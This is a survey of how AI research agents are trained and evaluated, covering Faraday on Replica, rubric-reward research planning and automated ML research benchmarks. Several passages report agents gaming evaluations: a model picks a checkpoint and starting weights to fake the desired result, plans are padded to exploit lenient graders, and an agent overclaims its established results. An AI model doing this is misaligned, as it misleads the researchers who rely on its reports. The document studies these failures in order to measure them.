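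Over 577,585 turns of Faraday's training, the judge gave more credit to the early and middle parts of rollouts than to the end. It also gave more credit to turns in which Faraday delegated work to its coding agent.

To test whether the weights mattered, Falck and colleagues continued training from a late checkpoint with and without them. The average reward kept rising with the weights but collapsed after about 50 steps without them. Around the same time as the collapse, the randomness of the model's outputs rose sharply and then fell. An earlier warning sign was the gap between the predictions of the model being trained and those of the slightly older copy that generates the rollouts. This gap began to widen before the collapse and eventually grew about a hundredfold.

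This is good evidence that the weights helped at that stage, but not that the method depends on them throughout. For the first 490 of its 659 steps, Faraday trained with uniform credit and a single judgment per rollout. The weights and the three judgments were introduced at the same time, and the ablation removed only the weights, so the effect of the extra judgments on training is unknown. Falck and colleagues also mention that another group reported negative results with a similar idea that used a different formula.

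The other ablation removed the coding agent, so the model had to write its own code. Training collapsed after about 300 steps. Before that, the model scored lower than Faraday had at the same point in training, even though it had 60 minutes per task and Faraday had 30. This run used the settings of Faraday's final stage. Those presumably included the turn weights, so the weights evidently don't guarantee stability.

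### A small model in charge of a larger one

Faraday was trained from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. It is instructed not to write code. Instead, it plans the experiment, gives Codex the work in small pieces, checks the results and decides what to do next. Codex used the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training and GPT-5.5 for the last stages and the tests. One outside estimate puts GPT-5.5 at about 5 trillion weights.

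In the main comparison, every agent attempted each task eight times with the same time limit and GPU. Faraday had a higher average score than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. If the three were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks. On the test tasks, Faraday's average was 6% above Claude's and 8% above that of GPT-5.5, which worked in Codex without Faraday.

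The 73% is not very informative because Faraday trained on the same tasks. At ten tasks per step, 659 steps come to about 27 passes through the training set, with eight attempts at every task in each pass. The 60% is much better evidence because the test papers come from fields absent from training.

The most convincing comparison is with the untrained Qwen model, which had the same instructions and coding agent as Faraday and scored lowest of all the agents. Faraday's lead therefore comes from the training, not merely from putting a second model in charge of Codex.

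The judge rated Faraday above the other agents on effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity, and about the same as Claude on implementation and integrity. Falck and colleagues also read the rollouts in which Faraday's lead was largest, which show the best the training can achieve rather than typical behavior. When the networks in one LSTM task failed to learn at first, Faraday's coding agent tried to set the weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 on its own chose starting weights that pushed the network toward the desired behavior, then picked a checkpoint that showed it. In a materials-science task, Faraday ran each training-set size five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5 ran each once.

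Falck and colleagues tested whether better instructions could do the same for GPT-5.5, using 24 rounds of automatic prompt writing. In each round, GPT-5.5 attempted ten training tasks eight times, and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the prompt after reading the rollouts and the judge's comments. The final prompt barely raised the score, although it was detailed and sensible. For example, it included warnings that agents often hand in their work with more than 40 minutes left and that they misread constants in the paper.

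Falck and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that prompting doesn't appear able to match the gain from training. Their prompt search used 1,920 rollouts, while Faraday's training used roughly 52,700, and they tried only one search method.

Faraday was also tested at the papers' original scale, on eight new figures, with up to eight hours and eight B300 GPUs. It beat Claude on five of the eight, with one attempt each, but two equally good agents would often split eight tasks that way.

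### Comparing the judge with experts

All of these scores come from the judge that Faraday trained against, so some of Faraday's lead could come from learning what GPT-5.5 scores highly in a replication, which the other agents had no chance to learn. To check whether the judge's scores match expert opinion, Falck and colleagues recruited 20 people who held or were working toward a PhD and paid them £150 per task to rank rollouts without knowing which model had produced them.

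In one study, 19 raters made 76 rankings of six rollouts each, on the ten tasks where the rubric judge and the baseline judge disagreed most. Kendall's tau measured how closely two rankings agreed. To calculate it, take the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

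| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Baseline judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| One expert with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with experts | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Baseline judge with experts | 0.15 | about 58% |

An agreement of 0.19 is weak, but the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.30, and no judge can agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. Using contested tasks probably lowered the agreement too, but there is no result for ordinary tasks to compare it with.

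The comparison between the two judges favors the rubrics less than Falck and colleagues suggest. When the judges ranked a pair of rollouts in opposite orders, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The per-task rubrics clearly made the judge more consistent, but a judge can be consistent about things experts don't care about, and the study doesn't establish that the rubrics brought it closer to expert opinion.

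The other study used only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead of both Claude and GPT-5.5. Eleven experts made 41 rankings, and Faraday came first in 29 of them. Chance would give about 14, so experts tend to agree with the judge when it scores Faraday well ahead, though they preferred at least one rival in the other 12 rankings. Falck and colleagues point out that this study can't show whether experts prefer Faraday on average, because it left out every case in which Faraday lost or won narrowly.

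A blind ranking of randomly chosen test tasks would settle that, and Falck and colleagues list it as future work. Scores on an external benchmark would also help. The team mentions PaperBench as a possible benchmark for a later agent trained on a wider range of tasks.

The failed prompt search is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that knowing what the judge rewards isn't enough to get a high score. Claude Opus 4.8 had the judge's comments on almost 2,000 rollouts but couldn't find a prompt that raised GPT-5.5's scores. However, training can also instill habits that are hard to put into words.

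Four researchers with papers in Replica each looked at Faraday's version of one of their own figures. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", and another noted that Faraday's code followed an equation in the paper more closely. But they also complained that a chosen problem was "probably too easy", that part of a write-up was particularly bad, and that some of the code was needlessly convoluted. This is a tiny sample, but the complaint about the easy problem concerns the kind of choice that the judge has to assess when an agent scales an experiment down.

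### Does judging afterwards prevent reward hacking?

Falck and colleagues consider a judge that reviews the work afterward harder to exploit than a fixed check, because what it looks for can change. This view has some merit. An agent that copies the published values into its plotting script will pass a test that compares numbers, but a judge with a record of every command can trace where the values came from.

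However, the target doesn't move very far. The judge can react to each new attempt, but the later stages of training used the same judge model throughout, and each task's rubric stayed the same. Over tens of thousands of rollouts, a model can learn what such a judge overlooks. Neural graders have failed this way before, as in the runs Gupta and Joshi describe.

The scoring also penalizes some kinds of cheating only lightly. Integrity is one of five equally weighted dimensions, so an attempt that scores 0 for integrity and 1 for everything else would still get 0.8. An agent that invents an experiment should lose marks for implementation and effort as well, but one that runs a real experiment and reports only the random seed with the best result might lose marks only for integrity.

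As evidence, Falck and colleagues cite Faraday's greater rigor and faithfulness than the leading models. But Faraday's integrity scores were only about equal to those of Claude, which had never trained on Replica. The examples of greater rigor come from the rollouts where the same judge gave Faraday its largest leads. Faraday would also have scored high if it had found a way to fool the judge.

Researchers could test the claim more directly by submitting deliberately faked replications and counting how many the judge catches. They could also train one agent with a fixed check and another with a judge, then have people look for cheating in both. In the announcement of Faraday, Falck and colleagues say they are still investigating how their methods might reduce reward hacking.

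### From replication to original research

Inherent regards replication as training for its larger aim, original research. A paper describes what worked but omits many of the settings and most of what didn't work. Anyone who tries to reproduce it has to guess the missing details, test the guesses and work out why an attempt failed. Falck and colleagues argue that designing new experiments may require the same skills, and observe that many people begin their research careers by replicating others' results.

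They propose specifying the tasks less and less. Designers could remove more than a single graph from a paper, vary the agent's time and compute, and eventually give it papers about experiments that nobody has run. They estimate that the papers from three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year.

As a first attempt at this, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 make two altered versions of one figure from each of ten papers. One version kept the claim but used a different dataset, such as pictures of clothing instead of handwritten digits. The other changed the claim, usually to its opposite, in the same setting. Claude rewrote the text, caption and target graph to match, so remembering the published result was of limited use. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. Falck and colleagues conclude that "in a weak sense" Faraday also innovates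 better, but they never compared the judge's assessments with those of experts on tasks like these.

Another difficulty is that some of the reversed claims are probably false. A well-known paper from 2006 showed that a neural network can compress images of digits to two numbers each and still keep different digits apart, where the standard linear method mixes them up. In the altered paper, the network does no better than the linear method. An agent that runs this experiment well will probably get the original result and have to report that it contradicts the altered paper, while one that trains the network badly may get a graph much closer to the invented target. The average score doesn't show which of these the judge rewarded.

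The changed datasets are a fairer test, and doing well on them suggests that Faraday isn't just recalling famous graphs. But even there, the agent is told what to test and what to expect. Michael Faraday, after whom the model is named, was repeating other people's experiments for a review article in 1821 when he discovered how to make a current-carrying wire move around a magnet. On Replica, an agent that stopped to investigate a surprise like this would use up its hour and probably lose marks for not finishing the graph. According to The Next Web, Inherent's platform is meant to work out which questions are worth asking, but Replica doesn't yet contain a task in which the agent chooses the question.

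## Rewarding research plans that are never carried out

Planning tasks need fewer resources than Replica's because nobody runs the experiments. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans, using goals taken from thousands of papers. They wanted a method for fields such as medicine, where no simulator exists and trial and error could harm people. They also note that researchers can often find faults in a plan before anyone carries it out.

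### From a paper to a goal and a rubric

Two language models turn each paper into a training example. Llama-4-Maverick reads the paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one, it writes a research goal, which describes the problem the paper's authors faced and their constraints. It also writes 15 criteria for a good plan and a summary of what the authors did, called the reference solution. Claude-4-Sonnet then cuts the criteria to ten and keeps the best example.

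The machine-learning training set has 6,872 goals, each from a different paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICLR, two leading conferences. The test set has 685 goals from papers that the conferences singled out as especially good. Goel and colleagues built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

One of the published goals is to design a system that improves the documentation language models read before they use software tools. The first five of its ten criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, for example that the system must be fully automated. The other five cover points the goal leaves out, for example that the system should decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions.

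### A grader with the answers in front of it

The main model they trained was the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans. The grader received the rubric and the reference solution, but the model writing the plans received only the goal.

A model can learn from a copy of itself because the rubric makes grading a plan easier than writing one. To write a good plan for the documentation system, a model has to realize that endless revision could do harm and that the system needs a stopping rule. The copy that grades the plan only has to look for a stopping rule, because the rubric already mentions one. The difficult part was finding out that the rule was needed, which the research in the paper had already done.

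The rubric is less helpful for deciding whether a particular stopping rule would work. Goel and colleagues therefore gave the grader seven general guidelines, which cover matters such as specific detail, overlooked flaws, justification and unnecessary cost. For each criterion, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and lists any guidelines it violates. The criterion counts as satisfied only if the list is empty. The reward is:

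reward = (criteria satisfied / total criteria) − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or isn't enclosed in the required markers, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten criteria earns 0.7, but it would earn −0.3 if it were 751 words long. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria, and language-model judges tend to favor length.

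GRPO then compared eight plans for each goal. For a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, this training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 12.0% to 29.7%, as graded by Claude-4-Sonnet. The model reached 20.9% when trained without the paper-specific criteria and 19.8% when trained without the general guidelines. Training it to imitate the reference solutions instead lowered its score to 3.4%.

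In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues used a similar hidden rubric and frozen judge with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Their model also improved on four mathematics and science reasoning tests unrelated to the documents, so the benefits of such training may extend beyond the rubrics.

### What 225 hours of expert review found

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained model and the original model for 100 test goals. Three experts assessed each goal, spending 45 minutes each, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their individual judgments, and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. A later conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also reports that experts preferred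 the trained model to Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the original model twice. Three experts who each had an independent 70% chance of choosing the trained model would produce nearly the same result, about 34 to 3. The experts evidently shared a general preference for the trained model but agreed little about which goals it did better on.

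The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements, 73.4% on likely research outcomes and 72.5% on soundness. It won only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. Training had made the plans more thorough but also more complicated.

The experts also judged 84% of the rubric criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan. This supports the individual criteria, but a rubric of necessary criteria can still leave out something important, and a grader can apply it badly.

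For the other fields, Goel and colleagues used GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet as judges. The relative gains were 12 to 22%. The average share of satisfied criteria rose from about 26% to 31% in machine learning, from 27% to 31% on preprints and from 40% to 45% in medicine. The model trained on medical papers did better on the preprints than the model trained on preprints. It had probably learned more about writing thorough plans in general than about any particular field.

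The three judges' majority preference agreed only weakly with the experts', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges were also much stricter than the experts about individual criteria. When experts considered a criterion satisfied, each judge agreed less than half the time.

### When the model's own grades stopped meaning much

Goel and colleagues also had Claude-4-Sonnet grade the plans during training. Both graders' scores rose at first, but after about step 120, Claude's stopped following the frozen Qwen grader's, which kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which measures the same kind of gap, points out that a constant bias in either judge can't cause such a divergence. More likely, the model had begun to learn what the Qwen grader would accept.

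The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the Qwen grader to overrate them. The grader also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while Claude rated them as less so. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude was right. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results.

However, this safeguard requires a second grader that is better than the first. Claude's overall preferences matched the experts' majority only 50.0% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them. Goel and colleagues add that developers of the strongest models would need human experts for this step, because they have no stronger model to use.

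Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem with medical and science questions. They measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training grader that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. Over the medical training run, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

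Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content, so the model included more.

### Meeting the criteria by restating the goal

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, object to the way earlier datasets draw the goal and the criteria from the same parts of a paper. A model can then satisfy many criteria by paraphrasing the goal. Suppose the goal is: "Plan a study of whether Muon trains language models faster than AdamW. Tune AdamW fairly, test several model sizes and use at most 500 GPU-hours." A model submits this plan:

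"We will compare Muon with a fairly tuned AdamW at several model sizes, using no more than 500 GPU-hours in total."

| Criterion taken from the goal | Met? | Criterion taken from the method | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes AdamW fairly | Yes | Searches learning rates separately for each optimizer and size | No |
| Tests several model sizes | Yes | Compares losses at the end of training, not partway through | No |
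| Uses at most 500 GPU-hours | Yes | Measures how the speedup changes with size | No |

This plan adds no decisions to those already in the goal. A grader that only checks for presence still gives it full marks under the first three criteria, but no marks under the other three.

The grader used by Goel and colleagues should reject the plan in both cases, because one of its seven guidelines rules out claiming to handle something without explaining how. But this only works if the grader is strict. Mahmoud and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed 37% of all medical criteria and 31% of all science criteria, judged by their panel's majority vote. Common errors included accepting text that met only part of a compound requirement or was merely on the right topic. Goel and colleagues had also noticed this leniency, and made their grader list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

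Criteria that repeat the goal have some use, since a plan that ignores the compute limit is bad. But the model soon stops learning from them, because a criterion no longer affects the advantages once every plan in a group passes it.

### How PaperGym separates the question from the criteria

Wang and colleagues divide each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. A language model writes the question from the first two parts and the reference answer from the last two, leaving out numerical results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then drafts one list of criteria from the question alone and another from the question and reference answer. It merges the lists, ranks the criteria by importance to the reference answer, and keeps ten. The full dataset has 20,000 examples from computer science, physics and economics.

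To measure leakage, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its criteria and asked which criteria could be inferred directly from the question. It judged 3.7% of PaperGym's criteria inferable, compared with 31.3% in the machine-learning set by Goel and colleagues and 34.1% in their preprint set. However, the same model had also written PaperGym's criteria, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of its leakage judgments.

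PaperGym uses each rubric twice. In the first stage, called self-distillation, the student model writes a plan from the question alone. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads the same plan with the rubric in view, and training moves the student's word-by-word predictions toward the teacher's. The student thus gets guidance on every word instead of one score for the whole plan. In the second stage, GRPO trains the model with this reward:

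reward = 0.7 × (share of specific criteria met) + 0.3 × (share of general criteria met)

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on the computer-science examples. The models' average scores on five benchmarks rose by 5.6, 5.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. GRPO alone added only 0.3 points for the smallest model and about 2 for the others. The trained 8-billion-weight model beat the far larger Kimi K2.6 by 73.5 to 73.2 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. On the machine-learning test set by Goel and colleagues, which is closer to actual planning, it scored 23.5 and Kimi scored 54.5.

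Wang and colleagues also compared three versions of the smallest model: the original, one trained on PaperGym and one trained on RubricHub Science, another set of questions with rubrics. Language-model judges ranked the PaperGym version first in 58.1% of cases and the RubricHub version first in 28.2%. This supports the PaperGym data as a whole but not the separation in particular, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on the dataset by Goel and colleagues, which had the most leakage. Both trained versions used only self-distillation, so the result gives little evidence about how well PaperGym's rubrics work as rewards.

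The GRPO stage made some results worse. After self-distillation, judges preferred the smallest model to the original for soundness in 72.0% of comparisons. After GRPO this fell to 62.1%, while the figure for novelty rose from 63.2% to 80.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to reward hacking, because the model wrote longer plans to match more criteria and their reward has no length penalty. They also note that criteria about the method outnumber those about experiments by nearly two to one. Separating the question from the criteria prevents a model from gaining reward by paraphrasing, but it can still gain reward by writing longer plans.

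### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

All of these ratings, including the experts' predictions of research outcomes, are judgments of text. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how reliable such judgments are. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI ideas for language-processing research as more novel than human ideas. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from a topic they had chosen. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19.

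The researchers weren't told where the ideas came from. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper. The papers received 181 reviews from 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas.

| Rating, 1–10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
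|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. Their overall rating fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas finished below the human ideas on every rating, but with only 43 projects the difference isn't statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the AI ideas' early lead was misleading than that human ideas are better.

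The reviews help explain the drop. Before execution, many reviewers assumed the method would work. Afterward, reviewers had results to judge, and they also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. Six AI ideas had called for human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. In most cases, ratings before and after execution were only weakly correlated across ideas.

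Si and colleagues studied only new prompting techniques, and their agent used a model that is now old. Goel and colleagues set an easier task, because their model received a goal from a published paper and didn't have to find one. Still, their experts had to guess at outcomes, like the reviewers who saw only ideas, so the 73.4% for likely outcomes deserves less confidence than the 77.1% for meeting requirements.

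### Good plans and poor results

More recent systems have a similar problem. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave nine systems a research problem from a paper on decoding movement from brain recordings, with one GPU and up to 72 hours. The systems averaged 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning but 42.2 for carrying out the experiments. These scores come from different rubrics, so the gap is only a rough measure. The number of claims established is a more direct measure. Each system had ten claims to establish, and in the first run the nine together established 14 of 90. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, reported success on eight claims but met the criteria for four.

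Poor execution was only part of the cause. Jiang and colleagues also had three systems start the experiments from the paper's own plan, and the systems' execution scores rose by 19 to 31 points. The systems' own plans had evidently lacked something the experiments needed, although the rubric may also favor the paper's approach.

A plan score can show whether a plan meets the stated requirements and includes the controls that experts would expect, but it doesn't reliably measure whether the approach works. The reference solutions in the data by Goel and colleagues summarize research that had already succeeded, yet they satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, while plans by the trained 4-billion-parameter model satisfied 29.7%. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries left out important details. The grader therefore gave higher scores to fuller descriptions than to approaches that were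 known to work.

Plan scores might still help researchers choose which experiments to run, but there is little evidence yet that models choose well. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them in sets of five, and other agents then attempted all of them. The models' top-ranked choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiment that language-model auditors valued most. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than taking the experiment each model had written first.

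The alternative is to run the ideas and use the results as the reward. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes such a system for training language models, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives details of a similar one, which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO. The reward was the accuracy an idea achieved, or a value that rose as the loss fell, and it was 0 if the idea's code failed. The average reward rose, but the best result didn't improve. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* reports that the models settled on simple ideas, that their ideas became less diverse, and that many promising ideas failed because the agent running them couldn't make them work. A model trained this way learns to avoid ideas that are hard to implement, even if they are good.

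## Research subtasks scored by automatic tests

Running experiments to test a model's own ideas is expensive, and when an experiment fails, the score doesn't show whether the idea or the code was at fault. Benchmark designers can reduce both problems by choosing the question themselves. They cut a research project into pieces, keep the pieces that a program can score, and give them to the agent one at a time.

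### Cutting up the optimizer project

The comparison of Muon and AdamW could be divided like this:

| Piece of the project | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| Choose the question | None |
| Decide what evidence would settle it | None |
| Write Muon's matrix routine | Unit test on known matrices |
| Rerun a finished comparison | Reported losses match the recorded ones |
| Tune AdamW | Loss on a held-out test set after a fixed number of steps |
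| Make Muon's step faster | Time per step, provided the output stays the same |
| Invent a better optimizer | Held-out loss at several model sizes, compared with reproduced baselines |
| Estimate how the speedup changes with size | Estimate matches the recorded trend |
| Stop when the evidence is strong enough | None |

A reproduced baseline is the score a published method gets when the designers rebuild it inside the environment. It is a fairer comparison than the score reported in the paper, because the agent's method and the published one run on the same hardware and data.

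No test checks the first two pieces because the designer has to settle them before writing one. For example, a test comparing Muon with AdamW has to fix either the amount of data or the training time. In language-model runs by Akhtar and colleagues, that choice changed which optimizer did better, but the designer makes it instead of the agent.

These tasks usually have a time limit, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours per task, but two of the agents typically finished within three hours. The program scored whatever they submitted, and that score doesn't distinguish a sensible early stop from giving up.

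Splitting a project into subtasks also removes the connections between them. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from real research sessions. The agent takes over partway through a session and inherits unfinished files and earlier decisions. Three models passed about 69% of the tasks when the checklist covered only the requested output and general standards, but 28 to 40% when it also covered the earlier decisions and existing files. In one task, the agent had to repair a failed training run. Two attempts got the training going again, with a loss that a simple test would accept, but one had changed parts of the method that the researcher was studying.

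AI agents do best on subtasks whose results can be checked. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to verify. They do much worse when the work needs strategic judgment.

### Running finished code and filling in missing code

CORE-Bench leaves the agent the least to invent, because it supplies the code and data of a published study. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the output, and a program checks its answers against the known ones. In the optimizer project, a question might be what loss Muon reached on the larger of two models. Getting the code running is a useful skill, since research code often fails on a new machine. But an agent could answer every question correctly without noticing that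 the AdamW baseline was badly tuned.

In ResearchCodeBench and EXP-Bench, the agent receives a working implementation with parts removed and must fill in the missing code. Unit tests grade what it writes. According to Lin and colleagues, EXP-Bench also grades the conclusions, using answer checks and a rubric.

Even a small unit test takes care to write. Muon's routine makes a matrix only approximately orthogonal, so a test for exact orthogonality would fail correct code. A more tolerant test would also pass a routine that computes the exact answer but is far too slow to use in training, so the test also needs a time limit.

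AutoExperiment varies how much of the code is removed, from none, where the agent only runs an experiment, to all, where it has to work from the paper's description. The check has to change as more code is removed, because a unit test calls a particular function with particular inputs, and an agent that writes the whole training script may organize it differently. The designer then has to compare final results, which requires a full run and doesn't show where a mistake is.

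### Raising a score within a time limit

If the program checks only the final result, the agent can have more freedom in how to reach it. MLE-bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. A program scores the agent's predictions with the contest's own metric and awards medals by comparing the score with the human leaderboard. By 2025, the best agents reached medal level in up to 47% of the contests. The contest organizers had already chosen the data and the metric, so MLE-bench mostly tests engineering.

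RE-Bench is closer to research. It compares agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems under time limits, and a program measures the result for each problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* dataset, which uses METR's logs of model runs, records each run as a success (1) or a failure (0). The success rate was 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6.

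The dataset covers only models, so the 97% does not measure performance relative to humans. Oddly, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 25% of its runs, a lower rate than the older GPT-5. With only seven problems, one unlucky problem or an unsuitable scaffold can change a model's rate a lot. Pass/fail scoring also does not show how far a solution exceeds the pass mark. Models newer than Opus 4.6 have almost no room left to improve on this measure, although their solutions may well be better.

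One widely used task, the NanoGPT speedrun, is very close to the optimizer project. The aim is to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Rank and colleagues cite an early benchmark in which the best agents, even with hints, recovered only 46% of the speedup that people had achieved. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents beat the human baseline in a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect in 2026.

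PostTrainBench gives the agent a larger task, which is to post-train a language model. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. The agent receives one of four small base models, one of seven target tests, internet access and ten hours on an H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. The tests cover areas including mathematics, coding and health advice.

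The overall score is a weighted average in which the weight of target i is proportional to

1 / (official_i − base_i)

Here official_i is the score of the models after their developers' post-training, and base_i is the score without post-training. A target therefore counts for more if the developers' post-training raised its score less. A hard mathematics competition gets about 23% of the weight, and a test of calling software functions gets about 7%.

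Claude Opus 4.6 was the best-scoring agent in March 2026 at 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. About six months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 9.9%. Agents sometimes beat the official versions on a single target. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where the official version scores 67%, but the agent could sacrifice every other ability, while Google was building a general assistant. *TrainExplorer* (2026) later reported 26.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but on only one of the four base models, so this result doesn't establish how far agents have advanced since March.

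Much of the gain comes from teaching the models to answer in the right format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models average 18.1%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, they score 8.5% without examples, although random guessing would give 25%. With the weights above, training a model only to guess in the correct format would add about 3.7 points to the overall score. Rank and colleagues therefore expect progress up to about 30% to be fairly easy, and consider closing the remaining gap to the official versions the real test.

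### Scoring new methods in several settings

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by applying standard recipes carefully. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure whether agents can invent methods that also work elsewhere. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas, from language models to robotics.

In each task, the agent may edit only the component under study, such as the optimizer. The evaluation code and shared settings, such as the batch size, stay fixed. In tasks where the agent could enlarge the model, a program rejects any model with more weights than a set limit. The designers made the editable region just large enough to fit every strong published method. They then rebuilt those methods inside it and revised the task if a rebuilt method did not reach its published performance.

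The agent sees the code of at least three baselines. It can take 20 actions, at most three of which can be tests, and it cannot search the web. Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

For a metric with no upper limit, such as speedup, the score can be written as

r = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

score = (3^r − 1) / (3^r + 1)

Here x is the agent's result, and worst and best are the results of the weakest and strongest baselines. Suppose the weakest baseline trains a model as fast as AdamW (a speedup of 1.0) and the strongest trains it 1.4 times as fast. A new optimizer then scores 0.27 for a speedup of 1.2, 0.50 for matching the strongest baseline at 1.4, and 0.80 for a speedup of 1.8. Metrics with a natural limit, such as accuracy, use another curve that also gives 0 for the weakest baseline and 0.50 for the strongest.

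The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in each setting, which for three settings is the cube root of their product. An optimizer that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.33, while an ordinary average would give it 0.43. An optimizer that merely matches the weakest baseline in any one setting gets 0 for the whole task. This rule is good for a benchmark of general methods, but in training it could leave many groups of rollouts with all zeros.

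The best human methods average 42.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Their average is below 50 because different baselines win in different settings. Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 with its final submission, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9. In optimization and theory, Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 against 41.3 for the human methods.

The human figure comes from published research, not from people working under the agents' limits. The agents had far less time than the researchers who developed those methods, but they had access to the researchers' code. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. Original components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why they should work.

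The same model therefore looks nearly perfect on RE-Bench, a little behind people on MLS-Bench, and less than half as good as professional teams on PostTrainBench. Each score depends heavily on the comparison its designers chose. None of the three sets of results includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Lyu and colleagues also scored some planning indirectly, by measuring how well the final method worked after the agent had chosen its own experiments. This avoids the need for a program to determine what a good experiment would have been, which it can't do. In five tasks on pretraining language models, they replaced two of the three full-size tests with a compute budget for up to 20 tests on models of 51 to 345 million weights. The agent had to decide which small experiments would reveal most about the remaining full-size test. Most agents used the extra choice badly. Scores generally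 fell, and only GPT-5.4 improved.

The designers checked that the baselines kept their published order at the reduced sizes, which rules out the most misleading small experiments. But this check doesn't guarantee that a new method will rank the same at full size. For example, nobody could have predicted from the order of the older optimizers that Muon's advantage would shrink as models grew.

There is some evidence that training on such work carries over to MLS-Bench. *MLExpert* (2026) compares a model trained for machine-learning engineering with its base model on 12 of the tasks. Training raised the score from 0.14 to 0.43 on a reinforcement-learning task, but only from 0.44 to 0.46 on compressing a model's weights.

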